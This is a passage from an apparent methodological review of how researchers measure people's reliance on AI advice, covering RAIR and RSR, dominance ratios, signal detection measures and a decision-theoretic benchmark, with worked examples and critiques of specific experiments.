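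They also take the RSR of 72% in the first group as a sign that people could tell when the AI was wrong, but the RAIR suggests that the RSR was high because these participants tended to keep their answers whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched in 30% of the cases where the AI would have corrected them and in 28% of the cases where it misled them.

With highlighted words, the corresponding figures were 39% and 31%, so that group may have been slightly better at telling good advice from bad. The accuracy results support this, since advice alone lowered accuracy by 1.6 points while advice with highlighted words raised it by 2.5, a significant difference (p = 0.02). More switching alone wouldn't have raised accuracy, because the AI was right only half the time.

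The first group shows the gap in the condition for complementary performance, because its final accuracy was higher than the AI's 50% but lower than the accuracy of its first answers. Neither group's final answers were significantly more accurate than its first answers, so Schemmer and colleagues found no appropriate reliance in either group by their own definition.

Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. We would expect this if trust makes people more willing to switch to the AI's advice but no better at judging when they should. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Schemmer and colleagues also report that explanations worked partly by making people more confident, but their table of results shows a larger rise in confidence without explanations.

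### People who overrate themselves

In the same year, He and colleagues used RAIR and RSR in their experiment on self-assessment. Participants answered two batches of six logic questions, each with four options, and the AI was right about four questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers then grouped them by whether this estimate was too low, accurate or too high. These are the results for the first batch:

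| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final accuracy | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

People who overestimated themselves accepted the AI's corrections less than half as often as people who judged themselves accurately. The two groups did not differ significantly in RSR. From these results, He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own performance leads to under-reliance.

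However, the causation may partly run the other way, because the final score that defined the groups depends on how people used the advice. Suppose two people each expect to get four questions right. One accepts a correction from the AI and scores four, while the other rejects it and scores three. The second person counts as overestimating herself because she rejected good advice.

The RSR figures are also odd. Taken at face value, they show that people who overestimated themselves gave up a right answer 73% of the time when the AI was wrong, but corrected a wrong answer only 27% of the time when the AI was right. The AI was wrong about only two questions per batch, so each participant's RSR was based on at most two cases, and anyone who initially got both questions wrong had none. If such people were scored as 0, the average would be lower, especially in the weakest group.

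About half the participants then took a four-question tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. Among those who had underestimated themselves, RAIR fell from 0.68 to 0.45 and RSR from 0.72 to 0.30. Among those who had overestimated themselves, RAIR rose from 0.24 to 0.36 and RSR from 0.29 to 0.52, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests.

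After the tutorial, the underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55% and the overestimators' rose from 46% to 51%, so both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators overconfident or put them off the AI, but these participants agreed with the AI about as often after the tutorial as before (70% and 68%). Chance is a simpler explanation, because people who score better than they expected have often been lucky and are unlikely to be as lucky again. A fair test would compare both groups with people who had misjudged themselves in the same way but didn't take the tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

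### Later results on explanations

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared several kinds of explanation. The 274 participants identified the birds in 12 pictures, before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right about 7 of the 12. Some saw which parts of the picture had influenced the AI, some saw two similar pictures as examples, and some saw both.

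| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The two groups that saw examples had a significantly higher RAIR than the group that saw only highlighted features, and a significantly lower RSR than the group without explanations. Casolin and colleagues describe this as people relying appropriately on the AI more often and relying appropriately on themselves less often.

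Examples may simply have made people more willing to change their answers. Without explanations, participants corrected 41% of their mistakes when the AI was right and gave up 11% of their correct answers when it was wrong, a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap was 28 points with examples and 23 with both kinds of explanation. So there is no sign that any of the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

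Highlighting was associated with a lower RAIR in this experiment, though not significantly, and with a higher RAIR in the hotel experiment. Casolin and colleagues point out that the task here involved pictures of many species, while the hotel task involved texts that were either genuine or fake.

### The dominance view

Cabitza and colleagues (2023) proposed another way to score the same data. They measure how far an AI sways its users, for better or worse, and call this influence technology dominance. They name all eight combinations, including those where the person and the AI agree. Their labels can be confusing, because they call a switch from a wrong answer to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance".

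They use odds ratios instead of shares. If something happens in n of N cases, its odds are n/(N − n). With the names from the first table, the two measures that Casolin and colleagues describe are

detrimental algorithmic aversion = odds of incorrect self-reliance / odds of correct AI reliance

automation bias = odds of incorrect AI reliance / odds of correct self-reliance.

Aversion below 1 indicates positive dominance, which means people accept the AI's corrections more often than they refuse them. Automation bias above 1 indicates negative dominance, which means they give up right answers more often than they keep them. In the running example, aversion is (11/89) / (11/89) = 1 and automation bias is (4/96) / (8/92) = 0.48, so the example shows neither kind of dominance.

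Casolin and colleagues argue that these ratios measure the same things as RAIR and RSR on a different scale. This is exactly true at the midpoint, where a ratio of 1 corresponds to a share of 0.5, but only approximately true elsewhere, because N includes the cases where the person and the AI agree. If we drop those 66 cases from the running example, automation bias falls from 0.48 to 0.43, even though the person handles every disagreement the same way.

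They prefer RAIR and RSR because they are easier to interpret, and treat a share of 50% as the threshold for dominance. Whether reliance counts as appropriate can depend on the standard used. The bird-watchers who saw both kinds of explanation had the lowest RSR of the four groups, which suggests that they relied on themselves least appropriately. But they still kept well over half of their right answers, so the AI did not exert negative dominance over them. As a group, they did better than both the AI and their own first answers, so their reliance was appropriate by Schemmer and colleagues' definition.

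That last conclusion depends on averaging over the group. When Casolin and colleagues separated stronger from weaker participants, only the stronger ones who saw no explanations achieved complementary performance, and the evidence for this was weak.

### Which measures do researchers use?

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten use the common definition, ten use the one based on RAIR and RSR, and two use the dominance view. Many experiments report several measures. Accuracy is reported in 16 experiments, over-reliance in 13, RAIR in 10, RSR in 9, under-reliance in 8 and the switch fraction in 8. About half of the experiments that recorded a first answer don't use it to calculate RAIR or RSR.

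The review counts 7 studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, 5 in which it had a negative effect, and 6 with no clear effect. Many of the studies used novices, which limits what they can show about RSR, because novices give fewer correct initial answers and have less knowledge to help them keep those answers when the advice is wrong.

### Does answering first change the behaviour?

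The sequential protocol can itself reduce over-reliance, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it as a remedy. According to He and colleagues, the study used three ways of making people think before they accept advice: asking for a first answer, adding a delay, and showing the advice only on request.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already worked through a case is mentally prepared and may stay too close to her first answer. They think this may explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Suppose that, in the running example, recording her answer first makes the person more reluctant to change it, and that otherwise she would switch in 14 of the 22 cases where the AI could correct her and in 5 of the 12 where it could mislead her. Her RAIR would then be 0.64 instead of 0.50, and her RSR 0.58 instead of 0.67. The protocol would make her look worse at taking good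 advice and better at resisting bad advice.

This is less of a problem when researchers compare groups under the same protocol, because both groups answer first. Some of the problem remains, though, because an explanation might be especially good at getting people to reconsider an answer they have already given. In a hospital where doctors must record a diagnosis before they see the program's, the sequential protocol matches the real task.

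When a study doesn't record the person's answer before the advice, Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting it using data from people who work without the AI. Suppose 60% of unaided people get a certain case right, but only 40% of people who see the AI's wrong advice do. Assuming the advice didn't also prompt others to correct themselves, it misled about a third of those who would have been right. The comparison gives the average harm from the advice, but doesn't identify which people were misled. Schemmer and colleagues regard both recording the first answer and predicting it as approximations to real behaviour.

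### Ratios from a few cases

RAIR and RSR are often imprecise because they leave out most of the data. In the running example, the person's RSR is based on 12 of her 100 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.86. The interval for her RAIR runs from about 0.31 to 0.69.

Most participants see far fewer cases. With 16 cases and the same proportions, a participant would have an average of two cases that count towards RSR, and about one participant in eight would have none, which would leave their RSR undefined (0/0).

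Researchers can avoid this by pooling everyone's cases before they calculate the ratio. But as Casolin and colleagues explain, pooling gives some people more influence than others. Suppose one participant rejects the only correction the AI offers her, and another accepts both of his. Their individual RAIRs are 0 and 1, which average 0.50. Pooling gives the second participant twice the weight, solely because he made more mistakes at first, and the RAIR becomes 2/3.

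Casolin and colleagues therefore average the individual ratios, and give anyone without usable cases a score of 0.50. This default pulls the average towards 0.50. If one person in eight gets the default and everyone else has an RSR of 0.90, the average falls to 0.85. Leaving these people out would avoid the distortion, but they may differ from the rest, since they were never right when the AI was wrong.

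Another solution is to include more of the AI's mistakes, as Schemmer and colleagues did in the hotel experiment. With 8 wrong verdicts out of 16, a participant who was right about half the time had about 4 cases for calculating RSR. But participants then worked with an AI that was in effect 50% accurate, not 86%. If they noticed how often it was wrong, they may have relied on it less than they would in practice.

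### What the two ratios leave out

The 66 cases in which the person and the AI agree don't affect RAIR or RSR. If she had corrected the 8 cases where both were wrong, she would have ended with 85 right answers instead of 77, but both ratios would be the same. Schemmer and colleagues reasonably exclude cases of agreement because nobody can tell whose answer she relied on. Still, agreement on a wrong answer can do harm if it stops someone from checking. Researchers can separately report how often people correct shared mistakes (0 of 8 here) and whether agreement makes them more confident in wrong answers.

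The two ratios also don't always show which of two people relied on the AI better. Suppose a second person faces the same cases, but switches in 16 of the 22 where the AI could correct him and keeps his answer in 6 of the 12 where it could mislead him. His RAIR is 0.73, which is higher than hers, and his RSR is 0.50, which is lower. He ends with 80 right answers and she ends with 77. But if the AI could correct them in only 12 cases and mislead them in 22, the same ratios would give her about 21 right answers in those 34 cases and him about 20.

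Accuracy under initial disagreement would rank them, but the ranking would depend on the mix of cases in the same way. Someone who always copies the AI would also get the same score as him, 22 out of 34. Schemmer and colleagues accept that there is no general ranking, and say that the appropriate levels of RAIR and RSR depend on the task. A hospital might insist on a high RSR if its doctors are there to catch the program's mistakes, even if they would make fewer mistakes overall by switching more often.

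## How does signal detection theory separate judging advice from accepting it?

When people become more willing to accept an AI's advice, their RAIR tends to rise and their RSR tends to fall, even if they are no better at judging the advice. Signal detection theory has separate measures for the ability to judge advice and the willingness to accept it. Sensitivity (d′, read "d-prime") is how well people tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion (c) is how readily they respond "yes".

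The online encyclopedia OECS explains both measures with a memory test. People study 25 faces, then see them again mixed with 25 new ones, and say whether each face is old. Calling an old face old is a hit, and calling a new face old is a false alarm. If H is the share of old faces that get a hit and F the share of new faces that get a false alarm, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

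The theory assumes that every face produces some feeling of familiarity, which varies a lot but is stronger on average for old faces (those seen before) than for new ones. A person says "old" whenever the feeling exceeds a cutoff. d′ is the distance between the average familiarity of old and new faces, in standard deviations, and c is how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the person is cautious about saying "old".

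Suppose one participant has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and another has 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are about equally good, even though the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. They differ in c, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second, who says "old" on much weaker evidence.

Researchers apply the theory to automation in two ways. In the older way, the signal is something in the world, such as a tumour, and the automation's verdict helps a person look for it. In the newer way, the signal is a correct piece of advice, and "yes" means accepting it. A radiologist who accepts an AI's verdict of "no tumour" is responding "no" in the first sense and "yes" in the second, so a value of c is hard to interpret without knowing which sense the researcher used.

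### Where should the cutoff be?

Suppose an inspector looks for cracked parts, and 20% of the parts are cracked. What she sees on a given part has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that sight would be if the part were cracked than if it were sound. If p is the share of cracked parts, Bayes' theorem gives

odds that the part is cracked = likelihood ratio × p / (1 − p).

If both errors are equally bad, she should reject a part when these odds exceed 1. Her cutoff for the likelihood ratio, β, should therefore be (1 − p)/p = 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the errors aren't equally bad, she should multiply this cutoff by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a crack is eight times as bad as scrapping a sound part, the cutoff falls to 0.5.

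Now give her an alarm that sounds for 90% of cracked parts and 10% of sound ones. With equal costs, 100 parts divide up like this:

| | Cracked | Sound | Best cutoff β |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 18 | 8 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| Silence | 2 | 72 | 72/2 = 36 |

After an alarm, the inspector should reject a part even if it looks somewhat more like a sound part than a cracked one. After silence, she should accept it unless she sees very strong evidence of a crack. Her cutoff for rejecting a part is 81 times as high after silence as after an alarm. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the size of this shift depends only on the quality of the alarm, not on the payoffs or the inspector's eyesight.

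### People move the cutoff too little

In experiments without automation, people adjust their cutoffs too little when signals become rarer or the payoffs change, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list examples from quality control, dental X-rays and military target detection, and find the same pattern when people have an aid. People with an aid use different cutoffs after an alarm and after silence, but the two are usually too close together.

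The cost can be surprisingly large. If the two kinds of part produce equally variable evidence, β and c are related by c = ln(β)/d′, so we can work out the accuracy of an inspector with a d′ of 1:

| | Cutoff β after an alarm | Cutoff β after silence | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspector without the alarm | – | – | 81.4% |
| Alarm without the inspector | – | – | 90.0% |
| Both, with the best cutoffs | 0.44 | 36 | 91.3% |
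| Both, with cutoffs that move half as far | 1.33 | 12 | 88.7% |

With the best cutoffs, she adds only 1.3 percentage points to what the alarm achieves alone. If she moves them only half as far as she should from her unaided cutoff of 4, measured on a logarithmic scale, the factory does better using the alarm alone.

Meyer and Kuchar show that this is a general problem. An aid and a person who each have a d′ of 1 can together reach about 1.3 at best. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the best they can reach is 2.06, so even a small mistake in how the person weighs the aid cancels the benefit of combining them. These limits assume that the person and the aid make their errors independently, but in practice they often work from similar information, which leaves less to gain.

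People don't always underweight an aid. In a 1974 study by Ingleby, participants listened for a faint sound while a visual cue suggested when one was likely. They mostly gave the cue too little weight. But when the cue was highly informative, they seemed to stop listening carefully, although the sound was still the better source. In other experiments, people kept responding to warnings that had no connection with the state of the machine. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that people give too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. This resembles poor resolution of trust, except that here it is behaviour that varies too little with the quality of the aid. (Meyer and Kuchar do describe someone who moves the cutoffs too far as over-trusting the aid, but they infer this from the person's responses alone.)

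### Acting on alarms and staying idle in silence

An aided person has two cutoffs, so she can respond wrongly to an alarm in two ways, either when it sounds or when it is silent. In 2001, Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it is silent. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes the two responses as somewhat independent and affected by different factors.

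Suppose the inspector's alarm gets worse and goes off for 30% of uncracked parts instead of 10%. Her best cutoff after an alarm triples from 0.44 to 1.33, but after silence it only falls from 36 to 28. If the alarm instead starts to miss 30% of the cracks, her best cutoff after silence falls from 36 to 12, while after an alarm it rises only from 0.44 to 0.57. So false alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and misses should mainly weaken reliance. The officers of the Royal Majesty relied too much in this narrow sense, because they took a silent alarm as evidence that the ship was on course.

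Douer and Meyer measured the two cutoffs in an experiment with 60 students, who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. An aid showed its verdict as a red or green light. Each student worked with a weak aid and a strong one. The researchers made the task easy or hard by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. The gap in the table is the distance, in standard deviations, between the cutoff students used after a green light and the one they used after a red light.

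| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best gap | Observed gap | Best d′ together | Observed d′ together |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students with the hard task and the strong aid moved their cutoffs about half as far as they should have. With the aid, they reached a d′ of 2.0, which is worse than they would have done by ignoring the rectangles and following the aid's light.

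But sluggish cutoffs can't explain everything in this table, because in the third row the gap was exactly right and the students still fell short of the best result. The researchers calculated each student's d′ from the lengths of the rectangles, which assumes that students saw every length exactly and kept their cutoffs steady. Misjudged lengths or shifting cutoffs would lower the observed d′, so some of the shortfall in the other rows may have nothing to do with how the students used the aid.

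### How far short of the optimum do people fall?

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, avoided this problem by measuring how well each person did without help. Across three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Each did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). The researchers told participants how reliable the aid was and, after every trial, whether they had answered correctly.

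Participants answered correctly about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have reached 93% by copying its answers.

The researchers then calculated the d′ that participants could have achieved with various strategies, given their unaided performance. These are the results from the second experiment, in which the aid said only "orange" or "blue":

| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
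|---|---:|
| Use the best cutoff after each verdict | +0.65 |
| Say "orange" if either the person or the aid would | +0.45 |
| Follow whichever of the two is more accurate | +0.25 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.08 |
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | −0.28 |

The fourth strategy, probability matching, comes closest. People often behave this way in other tasks. For example, if a light is red 70% of the time, they guess "red" 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always guessed "red".

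However, participants probably weren't matching probabilities here. Someone who followed the aid in 93% of disagreements would have had much more extreme cutoffs than the participants did. In all three experiments, the cutoffs moved only about half as far as the best strategy required. Bartlett and McCarley also warn that the movement doesn't prove that people adjust a cutoff, because anyone who tends to agree with the aid will appear to have moved it. So we can be confident that participants used the aid inefficiently, but less confident about how they decided.

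The first and third experiments also gave participants a number for the strength of the aid's evidence, which in principle allows much better results. These participants gained no more from the aid than people who saw only the colour. The researchers had told them that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely, so they may not have known how to use a rating of 2.14. Better presentation doesn't seem to help, though. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, the same two researchers varied the format of the aid's cues, and this made no difference. In the third experiment of the earlier study, they also gave points for correct answers, but people still weren't close to the optimum.

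Later studies found similar inefficiency in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it with security screening. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two faces matched. People helped by a facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. People may find it easier to combine their judgements with another person's than with an aid's. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of people worked together much more efficiently than a person with an aid, even when the aid had a d′ of 3.

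Efficiency can also be high simply because an aid is poor. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's sensitivity, but people came closer to the optimum with less reliable aids. Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), explains that the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, which is easy. If a researcher reported only the distance from the optimum, readers could therefore conclude that people used the worst aid best.

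### Correct advice as the signal

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the newer question of whether people can detect an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. Berger and colleagues build on this and treat correct advice as the signal and acceptance as the "yes" response. A hit is accepting correct advice, and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. A researcher could equally treat wrong advice as the signal and rejection as the "yes" response, which would leave d′ unchanged and reverse the sign of c.

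If we count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. In the running example, H = 11/22 = 0.50 and F = 4/12 = 0.33. Then

d′ = 0 − (−0.43) = 0.43

c = −½ (0 − 0.43) = +0.22.

She can tell good advice from bad, but not well, and she is slightly reluctant to give up her own answer.

These measures help with the comparison that RAIR and RSR left open. The second person, who accepted 16 of the 22 corrections and 6 of the 12 pieces of misleading advice, has a d′ of 0.60 and a c of −0.30. He is somewhat better than the first person at judging the advice and also more willing to accept it.

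She could improve by accepting more advice or by judging it better. When she and the AI disagree, the AI is right 22 times and wrong 12 times, so if all errors are equally bad, her best cutoff is β = 12/22 = 0.55. With a d′ of 0.43, that corresponds to a c of about −1.4. She would then accept about 95% of the correct advice and 88% of the wrong advice, and finish with about 80 right answers instead of 77. Doubling her d′ while keeping her present c would also give her about 80. Telling her to accept more advice is presumably easier than teaching her to judge it twice as well, but she would then give the AI's answer almost every time.

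The calculation must leave out the cases where she and the AI agree from the start. Over all 100 cases, she accepts 69 of the AI's 80 correct answers and 12 of its 20 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84. But if she ignored the AI, her answers would still match 58 of its correct answers and 8 of its wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.85. Including agreement therefore mixes her knowledge of the subject into the score, and makes her look no better at using advice than someone who never reads it. This is a serious problem for the concurrent protocol, which doesn't record whether the person and the AI initially agreed. It matters less when judging the AI's output is the entire task, as in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, where participants only had to confirm or reject information that an AI had extracted.

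The formulas also work for experiments that reported only RAIR and RSR. The table uses the group averages from the hotel-review and bird-identification experiments, so the results are approximate.

| Experiment and explanation | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hotel reviews: none | 0.04 | +0.56 |
| Hotel reviews: highlighted words | 0.23 | +0.40 |
| Birds: none | 0.99 | +0.72 |
| Birds: highlighted features | 0.55 | +0.71 |
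| Birds: examples | 0.79 | +0.42 |
| Birds: both | 0.61 | +0.30 |

People who judged hotel reviews without explanations were reluctant to change their answers and could hardly tell good advice from bad, which is consistent with their RAIR and RSR. In the bird experiment, people shown examples were more willing to accept advice and, if anything, worse at judging it.

The used-car experiment had a concurrent protocol, so its d′ includes the participants' own knowledge of cars, but we can still compare its groups. The groups with the plainest and the most informative displays had nearly the same d′ (0.32 and 0.35), but the criterion c was −0.31 for the first and −0.56 for the second. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies which report only accuracy and agreement miss such shifts, and finds that expertise doesn't protect people from them.

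### Advice compared with a second human

Berger and colleagues used their ten datasets to compare two ways of settling a disagreement between a person and an AI. In the usual arrangement, the person sees the AI's advice and decides whether to change her answer. In the alternative, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, the person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer.

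The researchers used existing data on 1,229 people and 3,220 cases, which included answers that people had given without advice. They paired these people in every possible way and calculated how often each pair and the AI would have reached the right answer.

The tiebreaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. The reason lies in the disagreements, which made up about a third of all cases:

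| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with the AI when it is right | Rejects the AI's answer when it is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

The d′ and c in this table come from the pooled percentages, so they are cruder than the estimates Berger and colleagues made for each dataset. People with advice had a d′ of 0.43, which happens to match the running example, but they were much more reluctant to switch.

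Berger and colleagues say advice works badly because people can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough and accept too little advice overall. The pooled figures suggest that the second problem explains most of the tiebreaker's advantage. Tiebreakers are hardly better than advised people at telling when the AI is right, but they have no first answer to defend. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. Advised people resolved disagreements correctly in about 17.5% of all cases, and tiebreakers in 21%. Tiebreakers therefore did no better on average than if they had always followed the AI, although this varies between datasets.

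In the hotel-review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. People could have matched or beaten the tiebreaker method just by accepting more advice. When people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, however, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their c was already close to neutral, and only much better judgement of the advice would have helped. A designer who knew only that people "under-used" the AI in both tasks might encourage them to accept more advice in both, which would not help with the book reviews.

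Berger and colleagues examined another 50,390 decisions under 16 kinds of explanation and found that explaining the AI's advice produced no overall rise in d′ or fall in c. The tiebreaker method was still more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all with hotel reviews, where a second person was little better than chance. People who were weak at a task generally had more to gain from advice, but they didn't accept it more readily than people who were strong at it.

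The tiebreaker method requires paying a second person in a fifth to a half of all cases. The tiebreakers in the calculation also did not know they were settling a disagreement. A second doctor who knows that the first doctor and the AI disagree might take more care, or might try to guess which of them said what.

The 34% figure also has limitations. In six of the ten datasets, the researchers could see whether each person changed their answer. But in the two colonoscopy datasets among them, at least two weeks separated the answers given without and with advice, so some changes may only reflect a doctor's inconsistency. In the other four datasets, different people worked with and without advice, and the researchers had to infer acceptance from the difference between the groups. They counted acceptance as zero for any case where everyone without advice already agreed with the AI, which underestimates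 how often people accept advice. For example, if people accept half of all advice that conflicts with their answer, but nobody disagrees with the AI in one case out of five, the estimated acceptance rate would be 40% instead of 50%.

In one of these four datasets, participants judged news headlines with help from a chatbot that was unsure about 65% of the true ones. The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong advice, which adds another problem because it is hard to say what accepting such advice would mean.

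Berger and colleagues report that their signal detection model correctly predicted which method would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. They estimated the hit and false-alarm rates from the same decisions they used to test the model, so the result supports it less strongly than it seems to. The result still shows that the two rates capture most of what matters for accuracy. A harder test would estimate d′ and c from one group of people and predict the results of another.

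### Unequal variances

The formula for d′ assumes that correct and wrong advice produce equally variable impressions. If they don't, d′ changes with the cutoff even when the person's judgement stays the same. Suppose a person's impressions of wrong advice average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, while her impressions of correct advice average 1, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If she accepts advice only when her impression exceeds 1, she accepts 50% of the correct advice and 16% of the wrong advice, and her d′ is 1.0. If she lowers the cutoff to −0.5, she accepts 84% of the correct advice and 69% of the wrong advice, and her d′ is 0.5. A researcher would conclude that her judgement had become much worse, although she had only become less cautious.

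This could have happened in the bird experiment, where the groups that saw examples had both a lower c and a lower d′. The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate was almost the same with examples as without explanations. But subtracting one rate from the other also assumes a theory of how people decide. According to OECS, every measure of accuracy does, including the percentage correct. To find out which theory fits, researchers need hit and false-alarm rates at several cutoffs, which they can get, for instance, by asking people how sure they are each time they accept or reject advice.

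### Few trials per person

Both measures are undefined for someone who accepts all or none of one kind of advice, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, gives the corrected rates as

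H* = (hits + 0.5) / (number of signals + 1)

F* = (false alarms + 0.5) / (number of non-signals + 1).

The correction makes the measures usable but also dependent on the number of trials. Someone who accepts all 4 pieces of corrective advice and rejects both pieces of misleading advice gets a d′ of 2.2. Someone with a perfect record on 40 corrective and 20 misleading pieces gets 4.2. Researchers should therefore not compare d′ between studies of very different lengths when many participants have extreme rates.

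Even without extreme rates, an estimate of one person's d′ is very uncertain. The 34 disagreements in the running example give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.3. This includes 0, which would mean that the person can't tell good advice from bad. Bartlett and McCarley's participants each did 100 trials with the aid, and every trial counted towards d′ because the signal was the colour of the image. When the signal is correct advice, only the trials on which the person and the AI disagree count.

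### Confidence

Many AI systems show how confident they are, and a person can use this to decide when to accept their advice without judging the advice itself. Suppose that, in the running example, the AI shows high confidence in 16 of the 22 disagreements where it is right and in 3 of the 12 where it is wrong. Someone who accepts its advice only when its confidence is high has a d′ of 1.28 and finishes with 83 right answers. Their d′ would fall if the AI stopped showing its confidence.

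d′ therefore describes a person working with a particular display. This makes the differences between Berger and colleagues' datasets harder to interpret, because some participants saw only the AI's answer while others also saw its confidence or a probability.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses signal detection theory to model the AI's confidence. It defines the AI's metacognitive sensitivity as how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, and shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence is more informative. Acceptance rates don't show this because they record what people did with the advice but not how much confidence the AI reported in it.

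## How much would a rational decision-maker rely on the AI?

The person in the running example accepted 60% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected only 14% of its right ones, which suggests that she relied on it too much. Yet she would have scored higher by always accepting its answers, which suggests the opposite. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) attribute such contradictions to the common definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. They instead compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Fok and Weld call this kind of standard strategy-graded.

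Guo and colleagues imagine a decision-maker and two recommenders, the AI and a person working alone, whose first answer is her recommendation. The decision-maker looks at the case and both recommendations, then chooses one of the two recommendations. In most experiments the same person is both a recommender and the decision-maker. A payoff rule scores each choice. The rule here gives one point for a correct answer, but a hospital could penalise a missed tumour more than a false alarm.

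### Benchmarks for the running example

The reliance level γ is the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI when it disagrees with the first answer:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ first answer).

The person followed the AI in 15 of 34 disagreements, so her reliance level was 44%. (This is the same number as her switch fraction.)

The rational baseline R₀ is the best expected score from following the same recommender every time:

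R₀ = the larger of E[score of the person alone] and E[score of the AI alone],

where E means the expected value. Here it is 80, the AI's score.

To do better, the decision-maker needs some way to tell when each recommender is likely to be right. Suppose the cases are photographs, and anyone can see whether a photograph is sharp or blurred. The 34 disagreements divide up like this:

| | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
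|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharp photographs | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Blurred photographs | 14 | 4 | 10 |

The rational benchmark R is the expected score of the best rule for choosing between the two answers, using everything visible:

R = the maximum, over all such rules, of E[score].

The best rule here is to follow the AI on sharp photographs and keep the person's first answer on blurred ones. Including the 58 cases in which both were right, this rule gives 58 + 18 + 10 = 86 correct answers. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in 20 of the 34 disagreements, a reliance level of 59%, so by this standard the person under-relied on the AI.

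The benchmark is lower than 92, the score she could have reached by always choosing the correct one of the two answers. To reach 92, she would have needed to know which 2 sharp photographs the AI had misjudged, and she could see nothing that distinguished them from the other sharp ones.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, Δ = R − R₀, is the most a rational decision-maker can gain from combining the two recommenders. Here it is 6 correct answers.

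Guo and colleagues then calculate how well a rational decision-maker would do with the person's own reliance level. They call this the mis-reliant rational benchmark:

Rᵐ(γ) = the maximum of E[score] over rules that follow the AI in a share γ of disagreements.

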